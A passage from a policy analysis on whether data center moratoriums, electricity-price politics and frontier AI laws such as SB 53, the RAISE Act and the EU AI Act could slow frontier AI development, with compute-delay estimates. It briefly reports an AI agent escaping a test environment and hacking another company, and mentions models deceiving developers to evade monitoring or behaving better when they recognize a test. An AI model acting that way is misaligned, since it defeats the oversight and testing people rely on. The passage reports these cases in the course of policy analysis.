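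For frontier research, the two taxes differ in a way that economists usually count in favour of the corporate tax. Suppose a project costs I and later brings in sales worth R in today's money. Without tax, it is worth doing if R is greater than I. A corporate tax at rate c that lets the company deduct research costs at once, as American law has done for domestic research since 2025, leaves

(1 − c)R − (1 − c)I = (1 − c)(R − I),

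which is positive in exactly the same cases. A sales tax at rate s leaves (1 − s)R − I. At 5%, the project has to bring in about 5.3% more than it costs. So the corporate tax takes part of the gain without making a profitable project unprofitable, provided the company has profits to deduct the cost from. Anyone who wants frontier research to slow down would count that as a defect.

There may also be good tax-design reasons not to tax companies' internal use of AI. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, argue that governments should distinguish final services from productive investment. Using a model to design its successor is productive investment, unlike a chatbot that someone pays for at home, so the usual economic reasoning would tend to spare the activity that most worries people who fear loss of control. In his essay, Casar instead proposed measuring the computing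 power used to train and run models as well as the number of tokens. That version could have covered research inside a company, but his office's summary of the bill mentions only tokens sold and revenue.

A severe jobs crisis would bring much stronger measures than a 5% tax. Leicht expects 10% unemployment would lead voters to demand a halt to AI deployment, since their fear would come from AI suddenly appearing everywhere. Developers could comply by withdrawing their agents from offices and using them for in-house research instead.

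## Electricity bills and limits on data centers

A developer that moves its agents from customers' offices to in-house research still needs chips, buildings and electricity. People oppose data centers mostly because of their own electricity bills, and hundreds of American towns and counties have paused construction. This is the only popular complaint about AI that has produced rules acting directly on compute, so it has the best chance of slowing frontier development, even if its supporters never think about catastrophic risk. So far, the pauses have held back very little of the capacity that companies plan to open.

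### How far data centers raise bills

Data centers raise demand for electricity, which pushes up its price where supply grows slowly. They also need new lines and substations, and a utility may spread that cost over all its customers. But a large new customer also helps pay for existing plants and wires, so in some places other customers' bills can fall.

The clearest increase in electricity costs so far was on the grid PJM runs for about 67 million people, from New Jersey to parts of Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. The auction for 2025–26 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion for the year before, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of it to existing and expected data centers. The data center share is about $140 a year for each person on the grid, though businesses pay a large part of it.

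A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, however, found that states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases, because the same fixed costs were spread over more sales. Its data end in 2024, before the largest AI sites opened, so the finding may not hold for the rest of the decade.

*Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports a projection by researchers at four universities that data centers will raise average electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030, and by as much as 57% in some states, with Virginia and Texas hit hardest. For a household that pays $150 a month, a proportional increase would add between $9 and $44, or about $86 in the worst-hit state. Bills also cover local wires and meters, so they may rise by a smaller percentage than the cost of power. People who blame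 data centers for higher bills are right about PJM's territory and probably right about the next few years, but nobody knows yet whether the national effect will be small or painful.

A state can deal with this complaint without limiting compute. In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need (Texas Governor's Office, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). A bill in Congress, the Ratepayer Protection Act, has a similar aim. Frontier developers could easily afford such rules. A one-gigawatt site that runs all year uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours, which costs about $700 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. A 29% increase would add about $200 million, a small amount next to the tens of billions of dollars it takes to build and equip the site. If fair pricing satisfied the public,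 support for moratoriums might fade and frontier developers would have as many chips as before.

### The pauses, state by state

Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped permits until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. The Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* explains that she supported a moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center at a closed mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base, and the data center was expected to create at least 100 permanent jobs.

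In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the state's environmental agency must stop reviewing most applications to build or expand data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more, unless the application was already complete on July 14. The pause lasts up to a year while officials study the effects on power, water, air and noise. Local governments can still issue their own permits. The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Read literally, this exemption might cover a cluster that a frontier developer used only for its own AI research, although Hochul presumably had universities and hospitals in mind.

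The order interrupts little that frontier developers were building. Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, points out that the state had not attracted the biggest data centers. The order may keep some away in future, since Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, counted more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, that were seeking grid connections in the state. The legislature had passed its own, broader moratorium bill, which Hochul's office called complex and in need of more work. On December 2 the bill had not yet reached her, and supporters were rallying for her to sign it, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

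Texas matters far more because it is the country's second-largest data center market, after Virginia. On August 3, Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data center waiting for a grid connection before approving any more. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, was tracking more than 1,800 projects with requests totaling 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. Officials knew little about the projects, and only 28 of the 377 companies the state surveyed about their water and power use replied.

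The Texas pause was weaker than it sounded. It did not apply to sites that generate their own power, or to El Paso, which is on a different grid. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called it "all hat and no cattle". *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) says two watchdog groups identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered the pause. The state's environmental regulators resumed reviewing data center permits in November (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). ERCOT expects to finish the audit of grid connections in December (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*).

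| Measure | Which data centers | What it stops | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's LD 307 | Large ones, including the Jay project | Permits until November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| New York's Executive Order 62 | 50 megawatts or more | State environmental review, for up to a year | In force |
| Texas grid audit | Any in line for the main Texas grid | Grid connections until the audit ends | Audit due to end this month |
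| Texas permit pause | Those needing state environmental permits | Permit approvals | Ended in November |
| Oregon governor's request | Those needing state environmental permits | Permits | A moratorium in practice since autumn |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | AI data centers above 20 megawatts | New capacity, until Congress passes a broad AI law | Pending |

DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes Oregon's pause, which followed a ban on projects involving state land. In October a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year moratorium in Virginia. If passed, it would affect more capacity than all the moratoriums in force.

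Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the only proposal that connects data centers to how the country governs AI. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), the bill would pause data centers with peak loads above 20 megawatts that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, as well as facilities for developing or running AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people".

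That condition is broad enough to cover both job losses and loss of control. Congress would decide when it had met the condition, so a majority that wanted more data centers could end the halt with a weak law, while a deadlock would leave the halt in place indefinitely. Brookings found little support for the bill, partly because many members of both parties fear falling behind China. But Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, has since called for a national moratorium.

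### The votes of November 3

Local governments have acted faster. In July, Brookings counted at least 100 local moratoriums. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 of the results went against data centers. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) covers these and the nine other local measures on 2026 ballots. Six of the nine were decided earlier in the year, also against data centers, and the other three are due in December. Of the 50 measures, 24 were bans or moratoriums, often for sites above 25 megawatts, and ten were nonbinding advisory questions. Nine concerned a particular project, and seven set rules for approval, such as requiring a vote on every large development.

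Ohio held 21 of the November votes. Sunbury banned sites above 25 megawatts, and Granville banned data centers altogether (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

A score of 40 to 1 exaggerates how united the country is. Residents had put most of the measures on the ballot by gathering signatures, so the votes took place where opposition was already organized. Backers of a statewide ban in Ohio on sites above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures their constitutional amendment needed by July, though they plan to try again in 2027. The local margins were still large. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists several Ohio towns where more than 70% voted for limits.

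The races for governor probably matter more for compute than the ballot measures. Ruddock notes that Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want pauses. Texas and Georgia are centers of new data center construction. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reports that analysts expect the Democratic victories to slow development.

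### Canceled, moved or powered on site

Estimates of the damage to the industry vary widely. Korolov cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts to investors, went through the projects one at a time and found much less damage. According to its October results, reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, places with local moratoriums had about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity. The moratoriums were likely to delay only three projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to open in 2027. Most of the moratoriums covered the wrong site or the wrong permit, or came too late.

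The two counts differ mainly in what they treat as a project. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) explain in SemiAnalysis's earlier study, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, that anyone can announce a gigawatt campus. They take a project seriously once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits. By that standard, most canceled projects had never really begun, and the firm's 2026 forecast for sites the biggest cloud companies build themselves changed by only about 1% over six months. In April, they classed 311 of the 410 gigawatts that large users had requested from ERCOT as phantom demand. The remaining 99 gigawatts still exceeded the all-time peak demand on ERCOT's grid, which is about 85 gigawatts.

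SemiAnalysis's count of real delays is more useful for estimating frontier compute, since a site without power or permits would not have trained a model in 2027 anyway. But the October audit left out the pause on environmental permits in Texas and came before the November elections. Knuhtsen and colleagues also put Maine's planned capacity at under 5 megawatts, although a $550 million project like Jay's would normally be larger, so they may be too quick to dismiss early projects.

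Even without a moratorium, local opposition has seriously delayed at least one frontier site. Oracle planned a campus in New Mexico for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, that would run on gas turbines built next to it. In March 2026 the state's environment department postponed its decision on the turbines and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which needed the same gas. Meanwhile, the state land office had refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators demanded a full review. Oracle had told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it to have power in 2029.

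More often, a company that meets resistance goes elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how developers buy land in several places, withdraw a proposal before a council can vote it down, and file again in a county more likely to approve it. Developers can also threaten to sue. Hill County, Texas, passed the state's first local moratorium in May and rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million.

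Other companies generate their own power. One developer in West Texas says it has a permit for 7.65 gigawatts of gas-fired generation on a single ranch (Hester 2026). The developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene first obtained minor air permits, which are more common for dry cleaners and car repair shops, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. On-site power largely addresses the complaint about bills but makes the one about air pollution worse. A state that wanted to limit compute would have to control air permits as well as grid connections.

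### How many months a loss of compute costs

The effect on frontier development depends on how quickly growth makes up for what is lost. Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor g every year, so that after t years it has

C(t) = C₀ × g^t.

Now suppose that limits on data centers remove a share f of this compute once, and that growth then continues at the same rate. The developer has (1 − f) of what it would have had. It catches up with its old level after a delay of d years, where

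(1 − f) × g^d = 1, and so d = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g).

The table gives the delay in months.

| Share of compute lost | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The faster compute grows, the shorter the delay from a given loss of compute. The right value of g depends on which compute we count. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI and updated in November, puts annual growth at a factor of 5 for the compute used to train frontier models and 2.5 for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. For a frontier developer's total compute, 4 is still the best single figure.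 Epoch AI expects the leading developers' growth to fall toward the world's rate within a few years, which would make 3 or 2.5 more realistic by the end of the decade.

SemiAnalysis's figures make it possible to estimate what the local moratoriums have cost. The 2.3 gigawatts they delayed are about 6% of the capacity due in 2027. If compute quadruples in a year, three-quarters of the total at the end of that year is new, so losing 6% of the additions means losing about 4.5% of the total:

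ln(1/0.955) / ln(4) ≈ 0.033 years, or 12 days.

Even this assumes that all three projects would have opened in 2027 and that nobody replaces them elsewhere. The loss would be more serious if it fell on one company. Epoch AI interprets OpenAI's internal forecast as about 12 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027. If all three projects had been meant for OpenAI, it would lose 19% of that capacity and be set back about 1.8 months.

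Moratoriums would have to stop a third of one year's new compute to delay the industry by 2.5 months. That would take a long and strict freeze in several of the largest markets. The delay would still be shorter than the 3.6 months that METR found models' time horizons take to double. A complete freeze for a year would set developers back by exactly a year, because in this model a temporary halt never delays them for longer than it lasts.

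A lasting cut in growth is different, because its effect accumulates. If growth falls from g to a lower rate h, a level of compute that developers would have reached in T years arrives later by

T × (ln(g)/ln(h) − 1) years.

If annual growth in compute fell from a factor of 4 to a factor of 3, the compute expected in one year would arrive 3.1 months late, and that expected in three years 9.4 months late. After about two years, this slowdown would cause a longer delay than a one-time loss of half of all compute. Moratoriums could slow growth if they kept spreading or frightened the people who pay for construction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Republicans and AI executives who fear that a slower supply of data centers will make investors doubt that AI companies can keep growing. Their fear is good evidence that they take the opposition seriously, but investment has not yet fallen.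 Axios cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that American AI investment will reach about $600 billion this year.

The formula treats any loss of compute as a loss to frontier developers, and they may be able to avoid it. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Suppose they use 40% and the world loses a tenth of its compute. They can keep everything they had by raising their share to

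0.40 / 0.90 = 44%,

and smaller companies, universities and makers of recommendation systems would go without. Frontier developers have the money to outbid them. This cushion will shrink as the leaders take more of the total. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world double their share in about two and a half years.

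Timing also limits what a moratorium can do. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a county that refuses a permit today reduces the available compute only from about the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's research staff in 2027. If they are right, today's refusals come too late to affect that step, though they could still affect how fast developers advance afterwards. If progress is slower than they expect, the refusals would start to matter at about the time the frontier developers use up their cushion.

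### What developers can do without new buildings

No moratorium in force shuts down computers that are already running. Linklaters notes that the Texas order did not affect data centers already in operation. Memphis is home to Colossus 2, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known AI data center, with computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The city considered a one-year moratorium this autumn but chose a shorter pause, according to Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026). Either measure would have left those chips running. A developer short of chips could also reassign some from customers to its own researchers.

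Critics of moratoriums argue that they leave the gains from post-training untouched. Developers can keep training a finished model on the chips they have. They can also write better software for it to work with, give it better instructions and build automatic checkers for its answers. Suppose a model solves a task half the time and a checker reliably recognizes a correct solution. Two independent attempts then succeed with a probability of

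1 − 0.5² = 75%,

at twice the running cost and with no further training. The software and instructions are mostly text files. They need neither a permit nor a new building, and no inspector could find them.

The argument holds for software and instructions but not for all of post-training. Reinforcement learning and letting a model compute for longer before it answers both use many chips. A developer with less compute would have to do less of both or take chips from other work. It would also run fewer experiments, so it might find software improvements more slowly. Nobody knows how much tools and instructions alone can improve a fixed model.

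We can add software to the formula by supposing that improvements multiply what each chip achieves by s every year. The delay in reaching a given level of capability is then

ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g × s).

If s is 3 and g is 4, losing a quarter of all compute causes a delay of 1.4 months instead of 2.5. The 1.4-month figure is a lower limit because it assumes that software progress continues at full speed with fewer chips. The true delay is probably between the two.

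### Building abroad, and a surge afterwards

If the United States stopped building data centers, companies could build them in other countries, beyond the reach of American inspectors, and some of those sites might be easier to steal from. Chinese developers could also use the time to catch up, which would add to competitive pressure. These are good reasons to prefer an international limit. They count for much less against local moratoriums or a pause in Ohio, because the projects that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe usually move to another American county.

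A halt on data center construction could also be followed by a surge in computing capacity. Companies could buy land, order equipment and stockpile chips during the halt, then install everything at once. After a one-year freeze, a developer whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would need to increase it sixteenfold in the following year to return to its earlier growth path. If it succeeded, the halt would have caused no lasting delay. The developer would have had an extra year to work on safety, but much less time to test each increase in compute.

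A surge that large is unlikely, because chips are not the only bottleneck. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several big makers of electrical equipment have sold out their main product lines for three to four years, and that a grid connection can take seven to ten years in some cities. A smaller surge is plausible, so the value of a halt depends on what people do during it. New York has assigned officials to study water, noise and the grid during its one-year halt, but the order doesn't assign anyone to study what the chips will be used for.

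### Why the limits still attract safety campaigners

Data centers are very hard to hide. A gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as a million homes, and SemiAnalysis can follow construction from satellite images and public filings. Outsiders can't follow training runs or internal deployment in the same way. Compliance with a limit in megawatts is also easier to check than the results of a dangerous-capability test, which can be misleading if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

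Such limits are enforceable in principle, because a grid operator can refuse to connect a site and a regulator can refuse a permit. Texas had both powers but used them loosely. It had no official list of its data centers, so the Texas Tribune made one and found at least 335 in operation. An effective limit on compute would need better records than Texas had, and would have to cover sites with their own power plants.

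A data center's power use is a crude measure of the danger it poses. The thresholds of 20, 25 and 50 megawatts are far below the gigawatt scale of the largest AI sites, so they also cover data centers that store photographs or process payments. The pauses apply equally to careful and reckless developers, and a developer cannot shorten the wait by guarding its models better. Regulators could change that by making permits conditional on safety duties.

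## Laws and bills aimed at frontier models

A few laws put safety duties directly on frontier developers, though no data center permit yet depends on how safely the center's owner trains AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. The two American laws cover internal deployment, which laws on deepfakes and chatbots almost never do. But they mostly require companies to explain how they manage risk, and neither lets officials stop a release.

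### Three laws compared

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | The same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can add smaller models |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but report within 72 hours | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents |
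| Internal deployment | The framework must cover it; regular risk summaries go to the state | The same | Mostly exempt if the model never reaches the market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can a regulator stop a release? | No | No | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but companies need no approval in advance |

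In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, the American threshold counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving work into post-training. It excludes compute the model uses to answer queries, and a small distilled model could stay far below the threshold. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would take about 17 months to grow from the EU threshold to the American one.

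SB 53 defines catastrophe to include harms much smaller than human extinction. The definition covers foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

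Suppose a large developer in California has the unreleased model described earlier, which could break into a power grid's control systems. The company's published framework must explain how it assesses the danger from internal use, how it secures the weights, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. Every three months, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. At the pace METR measured, models' time horizons grow by almost 80% in that time. The company can choose another "reasonable" schedule instead, whereas in New York it would need the regulator's agreement.

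The summaries are confidential, and nobody who reads them can order the company to stop using the model. The company publishes a report on the model only when it offers the model to outsiders. SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, even one that breaks no law, but only if their job is to manage the risk of critical incidents.

The incident rules also leave gaps. A company has to report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so it would not have to report a thief who only copied the model. Loss of control also counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behavior. An agent that escapes a test environment and hacks another company, as OpenAI's did in July, might not qualify. Ziosi and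 colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, conclude that California still needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the Hugging Face hack in late September, according to California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It filed a lawsuit over the hack in November (California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The state wants OpenAI's profits from unsafe development, which could far exceed SB 53's penalties.

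Those penalties are tiny for a frontier developer. The hypothetical company with $100 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every five minutes. The EU, by contrast, could fine it up to $3 billion. California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. New York may have one, because its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the RAISE Act, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

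In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A voluntary code of practice adds details such as deadlines for reporting incidents, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for less urgent harms. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state. But the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a model kept for purely internal work mostly falls outside it. Once a company plans to sell a model, its risk assessment must also cover the model's development.

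Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Its law goes further than the other two by requiring outside audits. Bullock expects the audits to disappoint because AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, who will compete for their business by being lenient. The state has neither the staff nor the explicit rulemaking power to prevent this.

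### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but its members produced several serious proposals in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first in June as a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would adopt much of SB 53 and add audits. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and again every six months. The auditor would see unredacted documents and judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could order extra audits after an incident. Licensing would let CAISI remove lenient auditors, which Illinois cannot easily do.

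The consequences of a bad audit are less clear. Bullock points out that CAISI could penalise a company that hired no auditor or withheld records, but perhaps not one that ignored the auditor's advice. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million. That is much more than California's fine, but still less than 0.4% of the imaginary company's revenue.

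Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. It has three sponsors from each party. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes a new under secretary of commerce who would license auditors, set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and evaluate incident reports. State attorneys general could also choose to receive those reports. The House referred the bill to two committees, and it does not appear to have passed by early December.

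A draft under negotiation in the Senate would give the government more power than any of these. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A company could still use a blocked model internally unless the duty of care covered that too.

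Hawley and Blumenthal, the sponsors of the GUARD Act, have a bill with a similar effect, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and would forbid companies to deploy a model that had not gone through that testing. Neither this bill nor the Senate draft appears to have become law.

The Trump administration has already stopped a release without a law on frontier models. On June 12 it used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a model called Fable 5. Anthropic had no practical way to sell the model only to Americans, so the order effectively took it off the market. Only ten days earlier, the government had announced a voluntary program for testing models before release. Bullock takes no side on whether the order was justified, but objects that officials improvised it with powers designed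 for something else and gave the company no due process. A statute would set out when the government may act and how a company can appeal.

California may go further than Congress. Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill that would slow AI development through what they call "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. SB 53 sets no limit on how fast a company may advance.

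### What part public anger played

Anger over jobs, children or power bills does not seem to have caused SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, more than seven months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The reasons listed at the start of the law include hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not unemployment, children or electricity.

Experts, advocates and companies did far more to shape SB 53. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter SB 1047 in 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which SB 53 cites. The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, as the source of the new bill. Anthropic endorsed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that other companies pushed for a weaker law and partly got it. Legislators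 added compulsory outside audits in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. SB 53 never included SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those close to companies' existing practices became law.

New York is a better test, because its governor dealt with both kinds of issue within four months. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the original text and followed California's law instead, removing the ban and cutting the maximum fines by 90%. Hochul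 signed the amendments in March 2026. In July, after data centers had become a popular grievance, she paused permits for large ones. Most of the public wanted more regulation of AI throughout this period, but she acted forcefully only on data centers, the issue that had brought people to meetings.

The federal bills came after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. The model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Anthropic's announcement changed politicians' positions within weeks, which years of polling had not done. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state laws. Trahan agreed after Mythos and, according to Bullock, gave its cyber capabilities as her reason. The White House, which had dismissed such concerns until then, also changed course that spring.

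Public anger about AI probably made the June draft easier to support. The draft would require 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, and Trahan presented it as protecting both workers and national security (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Obernolte instead stressed innovation, and later the need to spare companies from differing state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Legislators who cared mainly about jobs and those who cared mainly about business each had a reason to support the draft.

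But a popular grievance can also take time away from a frontier bill. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said the committee might take up AI legislation again, and that his talks with Thune and Klobuchar dealt with biological and nuclear threats. By then, OpenAI's agent had hacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned with a public warning. Public fear of catastrophe, rather than a grievance such as child safety, probably helped at that point.

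### Which state laws the preemption bargains spare

Public anger has had a clearer effect on preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. Each time, they had to decide which state laws were too popular to override.

| Proposal | State laws to override | State laws to spare |
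|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that restrict AI | General laws, and laws that make AI easier to use |
| Trump's executive order, December 2025 | Laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" standard | Child safety, data center infrastructure, states' own use of AI |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development; other undue burdens | Child protection, fraud, consumer protection, zoning for AI infrastructure, states' own use of AI |
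| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | General laws, and laws on the sale and use of AI |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the details unpublished | Not yet known |

The moratorium failed because it threatened too many popular laws. Negotiators cut it to five years and offered an exception for child safety, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had agreed to the compromise, withdrew her support because she thought it still did not protect children and musicians enough. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. At the time, SB 53 was still a bill and the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature. If senators had not been defending other laws, the moratorium might have made both unenforceable.

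In late 2025 Republicans tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill but gave up, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* recounts. Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal funding. He also told officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, with exemptions for child safety and data center infrastructure but not for frontier safety.

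The March framework repeats this division. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted states to keep their laws protecting children and their control over zoning, but not to regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

That legal argument is respectable and explains part of the pattern without reference to public anger. Zoning has always been local, while a model trained in California can cause damage anywhere. The argument explains the exception for children less well, because a chatbot that talks to a child in Idaho is as interstate as the model behind it. Organised parents and members of both parties defend child-safety laws. The frontier laws had broad approval in polls, but few voters would punish a politician for overriding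 them. The lists therefore suggest that public pressure protects laws on the harms people already complain about and does little to protect frontier laws.

Even the protected laws may be at risk of being overridden. Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and override two narrower California rules, on training data and watermarks. Bullock expects judges to interpret the draft more broadly than that. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a chatbot law might be struck down if a company could comply only by retraining its model. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds the line between development and use hard to draw.

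This uncertainty has kept child-safety and frontier-safety groups on the same side. Bullock thinks most of the bill's opponents in both camps would support it or become neutral if it clearly replaced only the three frontier laws. The frontier laws would then lose their most popular allies, but the federal system replacing those laws would have more staff and stronger powers.

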